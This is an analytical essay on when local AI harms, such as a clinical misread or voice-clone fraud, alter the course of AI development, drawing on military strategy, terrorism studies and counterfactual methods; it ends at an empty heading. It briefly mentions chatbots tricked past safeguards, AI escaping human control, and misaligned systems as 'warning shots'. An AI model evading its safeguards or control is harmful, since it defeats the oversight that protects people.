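# Assessing whether local AI harms change the wider trajectory of AI development

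## What does it mean for a local AI harm to change the trajectory?

AI systems harm particular hospitals, banks, families and company networks. Whether such harm also changes the course of AI development over the following years is a separate question, and people who study it draw on history, political science and philosophy. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the difference.

A hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans at night. The system misses a clot and the patient dies. The hospital settles with the family, the vendor corrects the fault, and two years later every AI law, product and research budget is what it would have been if the patient had lived.

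In another town, a fraudster clones the mayor's voice, phones a clerk and persuades her to transfer two million dollars from the pension fund. Insurance covers most of the loss. The town happens to be in the district of a legislator whose bill on synthetic voices has stalled. The story wins her the votes she needs, and within a year the law requires companies that sell voice cloning to get the speaker's consent and keep records. Foreign firms build the same checks into their products because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions.

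The hospital death is the more serious harm, but only the theft affected AI as a whole, because it led to a new law. In strategy terms, the death and the missing money are tactical effects, and the law is a strategic consequence.

### What counts as an AI incident

Both cases are AI incidents as defined by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. National governments helped to draft the definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use an AI system, or from a malfunction in one. Four kinds of harm count: damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;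 and harm to property (including lost money), communities or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum size. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD explainer on the same work, adds that it matters whether harm happens at local, national or international level. Local harm is confined to particular people, organisations or places, but it can be terrible. Even an "AI disaster", the most serious class that Perset and Aranda propose, may be localised. An event qualifies if it disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope using its own resources.

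Definitions differ on how to treat events that nearly caused harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to the comparison by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The broader definition is better for questions about trajectory, because legislators and companies sometimes react to events that hurt nobody.

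The hospital's case is a failure and the fraud is a misuse. In a failure, the system does something its makers and users did not want, or omits something they relied on it to do. In a misuse, the harm comes from the person using the system, which may work exactly as its makers designed it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses finer classes, including direct cause, such as a self-driving car misreading a road sign; failure to act, such as a fraud detector overlooking suspicious payments; intentional misuse, such as covert surveillance with a face recognition system; and human error, such as training a model on flawed data. Several classes can apply to one event. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, that is a misuse, and arguably also a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. The label matters because a failure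 tends to direct attention to the developer's testing, and a misuse to who should have access.

Perset and colleagues' framework has 29 fields for describing an incident, including the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry and the system's autonomy. One field covers actions taken in response, but none is dedicated to later changes in the law or in the conduct of uninvolved developers. A database built on this framework would describe the theft from the pension fund very well but could miss the later changes that made it important.

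### The trajectory as a set of graphs

The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave the word "trajectory" a usable meaning in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He described the world's trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, and suggested picturing it as a collection of graphs. Each graph shows how one thing that matters on a large scale changes over time, such as how rich people are, what technologies they have, or how happy they are.

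The same device works for AI alone, with five graphs.

- **Pace** is how capable the most advanced systems are at each date, and how fast that is rising.
- **Direction** is what developers build and for what purposes: chatbots, autonomous agents, weapons, tools for science.
- **Rules** are the laws, standards and treaties that bind developers and users, together with how strictly anyone enforces them.
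- **Safety practice** is what developers actually do to test, monitor and restrain their systems.
- **Control** is who owns or can direct the strongest systems, and who can obtain them.

Some of these graphs are easier to draw than others. Safety practice can be scored. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of leading AI companies, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Repeating the exercise every year would produce a curve, but it would track written commitments, and companies' conduct may fall well short of those. Control and direction are hard to reduce to a single number, so the "graph" for control is closer to a dated list of who has what, and the one for direction to a dated list of what gets built.

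An incident changes the trajectory if at least one of the five graphs looks different because of it. After the pension fraud, the rules graph jumps, direction shifts a little because voice companies now build consent checks, and pace probably does not change. Speaking of "the" effect of an incident on AI hides these differences, and two people who disagree about whether an incident mattered may be thinking of different graphs.

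### Two counterfactual questions

To say that an event made a difference is to make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without it. Discussions of AI harm involve two such claims, which people often conflate. One is about whether the harm would have occurred without AI, and the other is about whether the course of AI would have differed without the harm.

The question about the harm is one of marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors (2024) applied the idea to open foundation models, general-purpose models whose trained parameters outsiders can download, and used existing technologies as the baseline. If a criminal could find the same instructions with a search engine, the model adds little risk. They judged the research too thin to say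 how much these models add to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to make this comparison in practice. It breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. It estimates the parameters of each step for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how far a language model would change the result. The paper notes that this works differently when the danger is an AI system escaping human control, because that event cannot happen without AI and so has no ordinary baseline. Marginal risk is most informative for misuse, where someone with a harmful purpose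 would have tried something even without AI.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a local harm appears to change the trajectory. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that lacks modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Suppose that each of five successive models raises the yearly chance of some attack by one percentage point over the model before it. The fifth model then adds one point compared with the fourth, but five compared with the world before the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this danger a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs while each comparison looks harmless.

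Marginal risk and the effect on the trajectory have different baselines. Marginal risk compares what happened with a world where the fraudster has no AI system. The effect on the trajectory compares it with a world where the fraud never happened but AI, with all its companies, models and pending bills, is still there. In the pension theft, the marginal risk may have been close to zero, because a good mimic or a forged letter might well have fooled the same clerk. The theft still led to a law, because voters and legislators reacted to a story about a cloned voice without asking whether a human impostor would have managed as well. In the hospital death, AI made the difference, because a radiologist would have seen the clot, but the death did not change the trajectory.

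Outside AI, mad cow disease may have had this kind of effect on genetically modified food, even though the disease spread through cattle feed containing meat-and-bone meal and had nothing to do with genetic modification. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts of events that activists used to press for new policy, includes the disease among those that hardened Europe against genetically modified food. Opposition rose by double digits in many countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets withdrew products, and national bans followed. The evidence for the link is fairly loose. AI Impacts also credits the same outcome to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, and says it is less sure of the examples it has not studied in depth.

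Mad cow disease resembles what many writers on AI call a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but raises concern about a larger danger. Definitions vary. The reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people worry about the next one. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the same site, uses it for a public display of misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on aims its makers did not intend, that falls short of an existential disaster. A pension fraud would fit only the first definition, and even that one describes only a rise in concern. The concern has to reach a legislature, a company's budget or a laboratory's procedures before any of the five graphs moves, and often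 it leads only to news coverage.

### Four answers and three tests

Would AI have developed differently without the harm? This question has four possible answers, and the answer for a single incident can differ from graph to graph.

The hospital case is an example of **no change**. **A change of timing** means that the same thing would have happened anyway, only earlier or later. In Beckstead's example, someone else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison hadn't, so Edison sped things up. If the legislator's bill would have passed three years later with the same wording, the fraud shifted the rules curve sideways without changing its shape.

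**A change of path** means that events took a form they would not otherwise have taken. Beckstead's example is the United States Constitution, which was written by a particular group of men, could easily have been a different document, and is now hard to amend. Social scientists call it path dependence when an early choice becomes hard to reverse, as with the layout of typewriter keys. Suppose that without the fraud, the legislature would have made banks responsible for verifying callers and left the voice companies alone. Then the fraud changed which rules were adopted, and once firms have built their products around consent checks, few will lobby to change the rules back.

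**A change in the long-term outcome** is the rarest answer and the hardest to defend. It means that the incident changes the state AI development finally settles into, such as who controls the most powerful systems and whether people can still correct them. A shift in timing can sometimes lead to this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists delaying artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) among the ways to give humanity more time to deliberate before it makes irreversible decisions.

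Three tests from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* help to tell these answers apart. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) sets them out more formally. Significance is how much a state of affairs matters, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depended on the event, given what would have happened otherwise.

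Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, illustrates two of the tests, significance and persistence. If Oslo paid for everyone's flu vaccine, or spent the same money on snow sculptures, both effects would be gone by spring, but the vaccines would have greater significance. Stone sculptures might be uglier than snow ones, but they would have far more persistence.

Most claims that an AI incident changed the trajectory fail on contingency, which is whether the change depended on the incident. Say the law on cloned voices stays in force for fifteen years. If it would have passed three years later anyway and lapsed on the same date, only three of those years depended on the fraud. If no such law would ever have passed, all fifteen did. The law's text and effects are the same in both cases, so studying them can't show which case is the real one. A change of timing therefore has low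 contingency, a change of path has high contingency and persists for years or decades, and a change in the long-term outcome must score high on all three criteria.

MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic and say that other methods may suit some cases better. Significance, as they define it, measures value, so two people who agree on every fact about the voice law may still score it differently. For example, one may see protection for pensioners and the other a burden on small software firms. For AI policy, it is often clearer to ask first how far a graph moved, and to argue separately about whether the movement was good.

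Writers on the long-term future define "trajectory change" more narrowly than fits these cases. In EA Forum's *Trajectory change*, it is a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, models it mathematically as a change in the curve of humanity's value over time. *Past and future trajectory changes* sets three conditions: the effects must last extremely long, they must matter morally, and the change must not have been likely to happen a bit later anyway. Its candidates include the Indian caste system and the Islamic prohibition of alcohol. A law on cloned voices that lasts fifteen years would not last nearly long enough to qualify, even if it would never have passed without the fraud. It would still change the trajectory of AI, because the rules would be different for those fifteen years.

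## What separates a tactical effect from a strategic consequence?

The distinction comes from the study of war. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the use of military forces in combat, and strategy as "the use of combats for the object of the war". In his example, a commander who sends a column up one bank of a river because he is willing to fight on that side has made a strategic choice. Keeping the column on the ridge instead of the valley road, so that it is ready for a fight, is a matter of tactics. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine (2016), broadened the purpose from winning the war to politics in general, defining strategy as the use of force "for the ends of policy".

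Clausewitz classified events by their purpose, regardless of their size. He also thought strategy had no power apart from fighting, so a clever manoeuvre wins nothing unless it leads to battles or makes the enemy fear them. For AI, this means that anyone claiming a strategic consequence has to identify the particular harm that led to it and the steps in between.

Clausewitz's chapter on criticism adds a rule for judging events afterwards. Every aim serves a higher aim, so a move that looks right at one level may look wrong from the next one up. In 1797 Bonaparte attacked the Austrian Archduke Charles in northern Italy, drove back his smaller army and opened the passes through the Alps. This was plainly a success, but the government in Paris could see that the French armies on the Rhine would not be able to move for another six weeks. In that time the Austrians could have brought troops from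 the Rhine and destroyed Bonaparte's army, so from Paris the advance looked reckless. However, there were no Austrian reserves between Charles and Vienna, so the advance also threatened the capital, and the risk was worth taking if Austria would make peace to save it. Austria did make peace, on moderate terms. Clausewitz added that the higher the level at which a critic judges an event, the more other causes contribute to the result, and the harder it is to say how much each one contributed.

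### How often does violence achieve its aims?

Researchers on terrorism have tried to measure how far damage and aims come apart. The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) separated combat effectiveness, the damage a group inflicts, from strategic effectiveness, the extent to which it gets the policy it wants. He took all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, wrote down the 42 policy aims they had announced, and compared each aim with what happened. The groups achieved three of the 42, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, accounted for two by driving foreign peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon. The third was a partial success for the Tamil Tigers, who won control of coastal areas of Sri Lanka. (The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, so that success did not last.)

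Abrahms scored generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism even where a peace process may have produced the result. Counting the "limited" successes too, which he had left out of both columns, raises the rate only to 17 per cent. For comparison, he cites a rate of 34 per cent for economic sanctions, which few people think effective. None of the groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved any of their aims. He argues that governments take an attack on civilians as a sign that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever aims the attackers announce, and so see no point in conceding anything.

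Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, reached a much more favourable count. Of 11 suicide campaigns that had ended by 2001, he found six in which the target state had made a significant policy change toward the attackers' goals. The clearest case was the American and French withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 bombings. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the United States could not stay and risk another suicide attack on the Marines. Three others were partial withdrawals by Israel, one was the opening of negotiations in Sri Lanka, and one was Israel's release of Hamas's spiritual leader, Sheikh Yassin, from prison. Pape himself attributed that release to American and Jordanian pressure after a failed Israeli assassination attempt in Amman.

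Much of the disagreement between Pape and Abrahms is about what counts as success. Pape wanted to know why groups kept choosing suicide attacks, so he asked whether a group could reasonably believe that the attacks had brought it something. Abrahms asked whether the group got what it had said it wanted. He objected that Pape had counted two limited Israeli withdrawals as victories while the number of Israeli settlers in the occupied territories rose steeply. Pape also reported the growth in settlements and called most of the gains modest and reversible. If only complete success counts, they nearly agree, with Pape finding it in one campaign out of 11 and Abrahms in two aims out of 42.

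The rest of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Ten of Pape's 11 campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Abrahms avoided picking famous victories by using an official list, but that list is also biased because it leaves out movements that won and laid down their arms before 2001, such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, which had won independence by 1962. His success rate also depends on how ambitious the groups were. Seven of the 42 aims are the destruction of Israel, and the rate would have been higher with fewer such aims.

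Even on Pape's count, the size of the concession bears little relation to the number of people killed. He notes that American bombers attacked Japan's 62 largest cities with conventional bombs between March and August 1945, and he puts the civilian dead at nearly 800,000. That is well above many other estimates, but on any estimate the raids were among the most destructive in history, and they did not by themselves make Japan surrender. In April 1994, two Hamas attacks killed 15 Israelis. Five days after the second, the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw from Gaza, accepting Palestinian terms on two points that had held up the talks for months. Israel had already promised the withdrawal in the Oslo Accords and had missed the deadline, so the attacks probably changed the timing and some of the terms, but may not have changed whether Israel withdrew.

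### Does killing a leader defeat the group?

Killing a militant leader is almost by definition a tactical success, so it is a good test of whether tactical success leads to strategic success. The political scientist Jenna Jordan thought that it usually does not. Just after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, she wrote in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* that the raid was a major tactical victory but unlikely to be a significant blow to al-Qaeda. She had collected 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. Of the groups that lost leaders, 53 per cent collapsed, compared with 70 per cent of the groups that never lost one. Large, old and religious groups were the most resilient. A review from NDU Press (2023) of Jordan's later book describes an extreme case, in which the leadership of Hamas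 survived 81 targeting incidents.

Comparing 53 with 70 per cent is risky, though. Governments hunt the leaders of groups that worry them, and those are often the groups best able to survive. Time also skews the comparison, because a group that lasts thirty years has longer to lose a leader than one that folds after two and may never be noticed.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* addresses the first problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, as economists had already done with assassinations of heads of state. Whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1916 agents working for the US Army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank half of it and suffered only a mild illness. Johnston identified 118 attempts on the top leaders of insurgencies in a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign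 was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Those are large effects, given that in an average year only about 9 per cent of campaigns ended and about 5 per cent ended in a government victory. If failed attempts had made matters worse, successful ones would have looked more effective than they were, but Johnston found no clear sign of this. The countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations, so the two groups are closely but not perfectly matched.

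In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Bryan Price followed 207 terrorist groups in 65 countries from 1970 to 2008 and recorded 204 cases in which a leader was killed or captured. He found that groups that lost a leader ended sooner. He criticised Jordan for checking only whether a group had collapsed within two years, since the damage may take longer to show. The two also disagree about religious groups, which Jordan found hard to break. According to Fair Observer's summary, Price found that religious groups are less likely than nationalist ones to end in general, but almost five times more likely to end after losing a leader.

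The studies agree more closely on age. Jordan found that groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and Price reported in a later version of his article that the effect of losing a leader shrinks as a group gets older, perhaps to nothing. Johnston's design gives the best causal evidence, although he studied insurgencies and looked only at the year of the attempt. The studies suggest that removing a leader often has strategic consequences, mostly when the group is young, and that al-Qaeda, more than twenty years old in 2011, was a poor candidate for such an effect.

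According to Price, such an effect requires a leader who matters to the group and is hard to replace. The same conditions are useful for assessing AI harms. If a fatal error bankrupts a small company that sells medical chatbots, and three competitors take over its customers within a month, the error has made almost no difference to the industry.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to distribute malicious software that security researchers named NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom was useless because the program had scrambled the data beyond recovery. It spread from Ukrainian offices to the networks of foreign companies that did business there, and within hours it had stopped work at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A White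 House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion, which probably made NotPetya the most expensive cyberattack up to that time. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

Russia had been fighting Ukraine since 2014, through separatists in the east and with its own troops, and NotPetya had very little visible effect on that war. The front line hardly moved, and the Ukrainian government gave up none of its claims to Crimea or the east. Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union, which Russia had tried for years to prevent, came fully into force two months after the attack. Russia presumably launched its full-scale invasion in 2022 because years of lesser pressure, including cyberattacks, had not achieved its aims. Russia never announced those aims, so this is a judgement. If the attackers only meant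 to cost Ukraine money and frighten foreign investors, they were more successful.

NotPetya had a clearer effect on insurance. Merck claimed about 1.4 billion dollars from its insurers, some of whom refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their cyber policies from the following year. NotPetya was not the only reason for the change, but it was the best-known example in the industry. The attack therefore helped change the insurance contracts of companies with no part in the war, even though it had little effect on the war itself.

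### Damage, operations and strategy

Clausewitz divided war into tactics and strategy. Soviet officers in the 1920s added an operational level between them, where a commander links battles into a campaign. A middle level is useful for AI incidents too, because many of them disrupt an organisation for weeks without changing anything larger. The damage level covers what the event broke or cost, and whom it hurt. The operational level covers how organisations work in the following weeks and months, such as when a port closes or a company withdraws a product. The strategic level covers changes in any of the five graphs of the trajectory. The table applies the three levels to NotPetya and to the two hypothetical cases of the hospital and the pension fund, with a few operational details added.

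| Event | Damage | Operations | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | More than 10 billion dollars | Shipping, drug production and offices stop for days or weeks | Little effect on the war; new exclusions in cyber insurance |
| Missed clot in a hospital | One death | The hospital turns the system off until the vendor corrects it | None |
| Cloned voice of a mayor | Two million dollars, mostly insured | The town requires a second signature on transfers | A law on voice cloning that foreign firms also follow |

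It is a mistake to infer an event's strategic consequence from its damage alone, as NotPetya and the bombing of Japan's cities show. People often do this after large incidents, partly because damage is the first thing anyone can count and partly because it seems disrespectful to say that a terrible event changed nothing. Damage is some evidence, because more destructive events attract more attention and give more people a reason to act. But it is weak evidence, and it doesn't indicate which trend will change.

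The opposite mistake is to dismiss an event because it did little damage. Clausewitz was right that every cause in a war, however small, affects the final result to some degree, but the effect may be far too small to notice. More importantly, small events can attract attention, which sometimes leads to policy. Abrahms left international attention and support out of his count because he was measuring policy change in the target country, but he accepted that terrorism often wins them. In a footnote he cites the hijacking of an American airliner by Palestinian militants in 1969, three months before the UN General Assembly recognised the "inalienable rights" of the Palestinian people. Nobody can prove that the hijacking caused the resolution, and by Abrahms's measure the hijackers' group achieved neither of its aims, which were to destroy Israel and to found a Marxist Palestine.

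### Accidents have no aim

The military comparison does not fit accidents, because they have no aim to compare with the outcome. Abrahms could score a group's success because the group had announced what it wanted. The hospital's software was not designed to change health policy, so a "success rate" would be meaningless. Misuse does involve an aim, but usually a local one. The pension thief wanted two million dollars and got it, but did not plan the law that followed, which made the next theft harder. For AI incidents, a strategic consequence therefore has to mean a change in the trajectory of AI development, whether or not anyone intended it.

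An accident has no aim, so it also cannot be part of a campaign. Much of the pressure that Pape describes comes from the expectation of further attacks, which the attackers can promise to stop. After a software fault, there is no attacker to negotiate with. Regulators may still strongly expect more harm after a death in one hospital if they learn that the same model is running in a thousand others.

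Governments also have a reason to resist terrorists that does not apply to accidents. A state that gives in to a bomber may invite the next one, and Abrahms thinks that states hold out partly because they believe the attackers want to destroy them. A legislature that tightens the rules on medical software after a patient dies rewards no one for the death. Accidents may therefore change policy more easily than attacks of similar size, and the low success rates of terrorist groups are a poor guide to how often AI accidents will matter. However, companies that would have to pay for the new rules may still oppose them, and an accident gives the public no enemy to unite against.

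## How can we judge what would have happened otherwise?

The claim that the pension theft led to the law on cloned voices is hard to test because it is a causal claim about one event. A drug trial can compare a thousand patients who took the drug with a thousand who did not, but there was only one theft from that town and only one vote on that bill.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, pointed out that a researcher with one case and one suspected cause has too few cases for a valid causal estimate. To find a study's degrees of freedom, subtract the number of explanatory variables from the number of cases, then take away one more. Here that gives minus one, and a valid estimate is impossible when the number is negative. Fearon saw only two ways to add cases. The researcher can imagine the same case without the cause and ask whether the outcome would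 still have happened, or look for real cases that are similar but lack the cause, such as legislatures with a stalled voice bill and no theft.

Comparing real cases still relies on counterfactuals. Someone who compares twenty legislatures is assuming that if the theft had struck a different town, the other causes of new laws would not have differed systematically. Fearon showed that this is equivalent to the standard regression assumption that the suspected cause is unrelated to all the causes the analyst left out. Suppose that voice thieves prefer states with weak banking rules, and that weak banking rules also make legislators more eager to pass new laws. The analyst would then attribute to the thefts an effect that is partly due to the banking rules. Some research designs reduce this problem, but many AI incidents have so few real parallels that researchers must rely mostly on the imagined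 case.

The sociologist Max Weber defended imagined cases in 1905, writing that "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) quotes him and adds that the kind of causal claim matters. "The theft led to the law" can mean that the theft was necessary for the law or that it was sufficient. If it was necessary, there would have been no law without it, and that counterfactual simply restates the claim. If it was merely sufficient, the claim implies nothing about a world without the theft, because something else might have been sufficient too.

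### Three parts and six criteria

A counterfactual has an antecedent, which is the imagined change, and a consequent, which is what would have followed. In "If the clerk had hung up, the state would have had no law on cloned voices three years later," the antecedent is the clerk hanging up and the consequent is the missing law. Connecting principles are the beliefs that link the two, such as the belief that stalled bills rarely pass without a public scandal. The argument depends on these principles, but people often leave them unstated.

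The best-known criteria for judging counterfactual arguments come from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin. The table lists their six criteria, with a test question and an example from the pension theft for each.

| Criterion | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, and what exactly follows? | "Without the theft, AI policy would be weaker" fails, because it names no law and no date |
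| Logical consistency, or cotenability | Can all the imagined facts hold together? | The clerk hangs up because everyone knows about cloned voices, yet legislators have never heard of them: this fails |
| Historical consistency, or minimal rewrite | How much of the real record has to change? | The clerk rings the mayor back: very little |
| Theoretical consistency | Do well-established theories support the link? | Theories of how issues reach legislators allow for a scandal reviving a bill |
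| Statistical consistency | Do known frequencies support the link? | If nine in ten stalled bills die, "it would have passed anyway" needs special evidence |
| Projectability | Does the connecting principle predict anything we can check elsewhere? | If scandals revive bills, similar frauds in other states should have done so too |

Counterfactuals are hard to state clearly. Levy's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, which many historians regard as the trigger of the First World War. The archduke might have survived because the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, missed, hit only the archduke's wife, or gave up after an accomplice's bomb failed, or because there was never any plot. Austria might have responded differently in each case. "No war" is also ambiguous, since it could mean no world war or no local war with Serbia, and could refer to that summer or to several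 years. But each added detail makes the scenario less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

### Changing as little as possible

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the antecedent should alter as few established facts as possible, but the consequent can be enormous. The archduke's survival meets the rule easily. A bomb had missed him earlier that day, and Princip got his chance only because the procession took a wrong turn and the car stopped in front of him to back up. If the driver had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have survived.

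The rule exists for the same reason that experimenters change one thing at a time. If an imagined history differs from the real one in six respects, nobody can tell which one produced a different outcome. Levy adds that the best antecedents were more likely beforehand than what actually happened. For example, he thinks the attempt on the archduke was more likely to fail than succeed that morning.

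Deep features of a society rarely make good antecedents for counterfactuals. For example, whatever might have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy in particular with preventing the Cold War. Similarly, "if no company had ever been in a hurry to release AI models" is a poor antecedent for judging one accident, but "if the hospital had kept a radiologist on the night shift" may be a good one.

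Whether we can reasonably imagine a different decision depends on why people rejected the alternative. Levy accepts imagining that leaders chose an option they had overlooked because a message went astray or because an erratic leader ignored it for no clear reason. He does not accept this for an option they passed over because they thought it too costly or expected to suffer politically for it, since the same reasons would still have applied. If a company's staff proposed delaying a release and their managers narrowly voted against it, we can reasonably imagine the delay. But if the managers had promised investors a launch date and would have lost their jobs by missing it, we would have to imagine different investors too.

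The answer also depends on how we imagine the event not happening. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this by asking what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal. If there was none because he had not been shopping, there was probably no bread either. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread. He thinks it is sensible to remove only the oatmeal and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged, rather than look for the most likely history in which it was missing. For the theft, this means imagining that the thief's call failed to connect. If we instead imagined that the town escaped because a new national rule made banks check every large transfer, that rule would also have affected the bill.

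Virmajoki does not think the minimal-rewrite rule applies in every case. If a far-fetched change would have altered the outcome, the thing changed still helps to explain that outcome. He values the rule mainly because small changes keep us closer to cases we know and show how easily events could have gone differently. The rule therefore suits the question of whether AI would have developed differently without one incident.

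### Imagined facts that hold together

Cotenability means that the antecedent, the connecting principles and any further assumptions can all be true at once. In the standard example of failure, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because people would have developed other transport, including the internal combustion engine and the car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads, so Fogel's assumption undermined the antecedent that there were no railroads. Elster did not show that Fogel's conclusion was false. Levy notes that the argument might be rescued if laws, finance or politics could have blocked railroads without blocking cars.

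Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives a less obvious example of this problem. Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election to John F. Kennedy, was the more hawkish of the two. If he had won, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 instead of blockading the island. But a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Fidel Castro would then probably have fallen, leaving no communist Cuba to put missiles in and so no missiles to bomb.

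Claims about AI can go wrong in the same way. Someone might argue that without a certain chatbot scandal, a company would have kept its weak safeguards for years because its managers cared only about growth. But such managers might also have released riskier products sooner, and another scandal might have followed within months.

Virmajoki thinks that people sometimes apply the cotenability requirement too strictly. For example, a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This is clearly true, although the doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that moment. The antecedent may break a regularity once, as if someone had reached in and changed the number, as long as the regularities hold afterwards. This reading seems right. Even on this reading, the objections to Fogel and to the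 Nixon story still hold, because in both the conflict arises after the imagined change.

### Are the criteria too strict?

Lebow thought that social science could not meet several of these standards. One is that a counterfactual should agree with well-established theory, but he found no generally accepted theories in international relations, comparative politics or history. Without them, this standard either excludes nearly every counterfactual or lets each school of thought accept the ones it prefers. During the Cold War, for instance, many American scholars and officials readily accepted counterfactuals that assumed an expansionist Soviet Union.

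Lebow also criticised a rule that Fearon added in 1996, to consider only counterfactuals whose causes lie close to their effects in time and space, because he thought it would exclude many of the most interesting cases. The political scientist Steven Weber objected that the rule rewards people for varying only the causes they already understand, and that if we knew which changes were minimal, we would hardly need counterfactuals.

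Lebow instead argues that the choice of counterfactual depends on its purpose. A plausible-world counterfactual changes something that could easily have gone differently, such as an illness, a close election or a wrong turn. A miracle counterfactual changes something that could not have gone differently, or not without altering everything around it. His example is the political scientist John Mueller's argument that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. Removing the weapons means changing a century of science and politics, but it still exposes assumptions by making people who credit the bomb with keeping the peace explain why. Asking what would have happened if nobody had built large language models might help to test a theory about AI and employment, but it can't show whether a particular fraud changed a particular law.

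Lebow kept clarity, cotenability and a looser version of minimal rewrite as criteria for plausible worlds. In his version of minimal rewrite, several small, realistic changes may be better than one unrealistic change. He asked for theories to be stated openly, even if they were not established. His other criteria concern what else would have changed, and he conceded that all the criteria together can only weed out bad counterfactuals, not validate good ones. That is enough for loosening fixed ideas about the past, but judging an AI incident requires more, because the aim is to find out what the incident actually did.

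Levy's revision is more useful for that purpose. He combines statistical consistency and projectability into one requirement, that the connecting principles agree with theory and evidence, and he accepts generalisations that hold only under stated conditions. He accepts documents and case studies as evidence when there are no statistics. He also wants the analyst to know the case well, including the beliefs, interests and institutions of everyone involved when the imagined history departs from the real one. He thinks confidence should fall as the causal chain gets longer.

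Lebow calculated how quickly the probability of a hypothetical chain of events falls as steps are added. He imagined that if Mozart had lived to 65, a new artistic style would have kept romanticism weak, softened nationalism and so prevented the world wars and the Holocaust. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, a chain of five would have a probability of about 3 per cent, and a chain of eight less than half a per cent. These low figures apply only to that alternative. History could have differed in many other ways, so even if one alternative was improbable, the real outcome was not necessarily inevitable. For AI incidents, it is therefore safer to claim that a law would not have existed without the incident than to claim which law the legislature would have passed instead.

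### Would events have returned to the same course?

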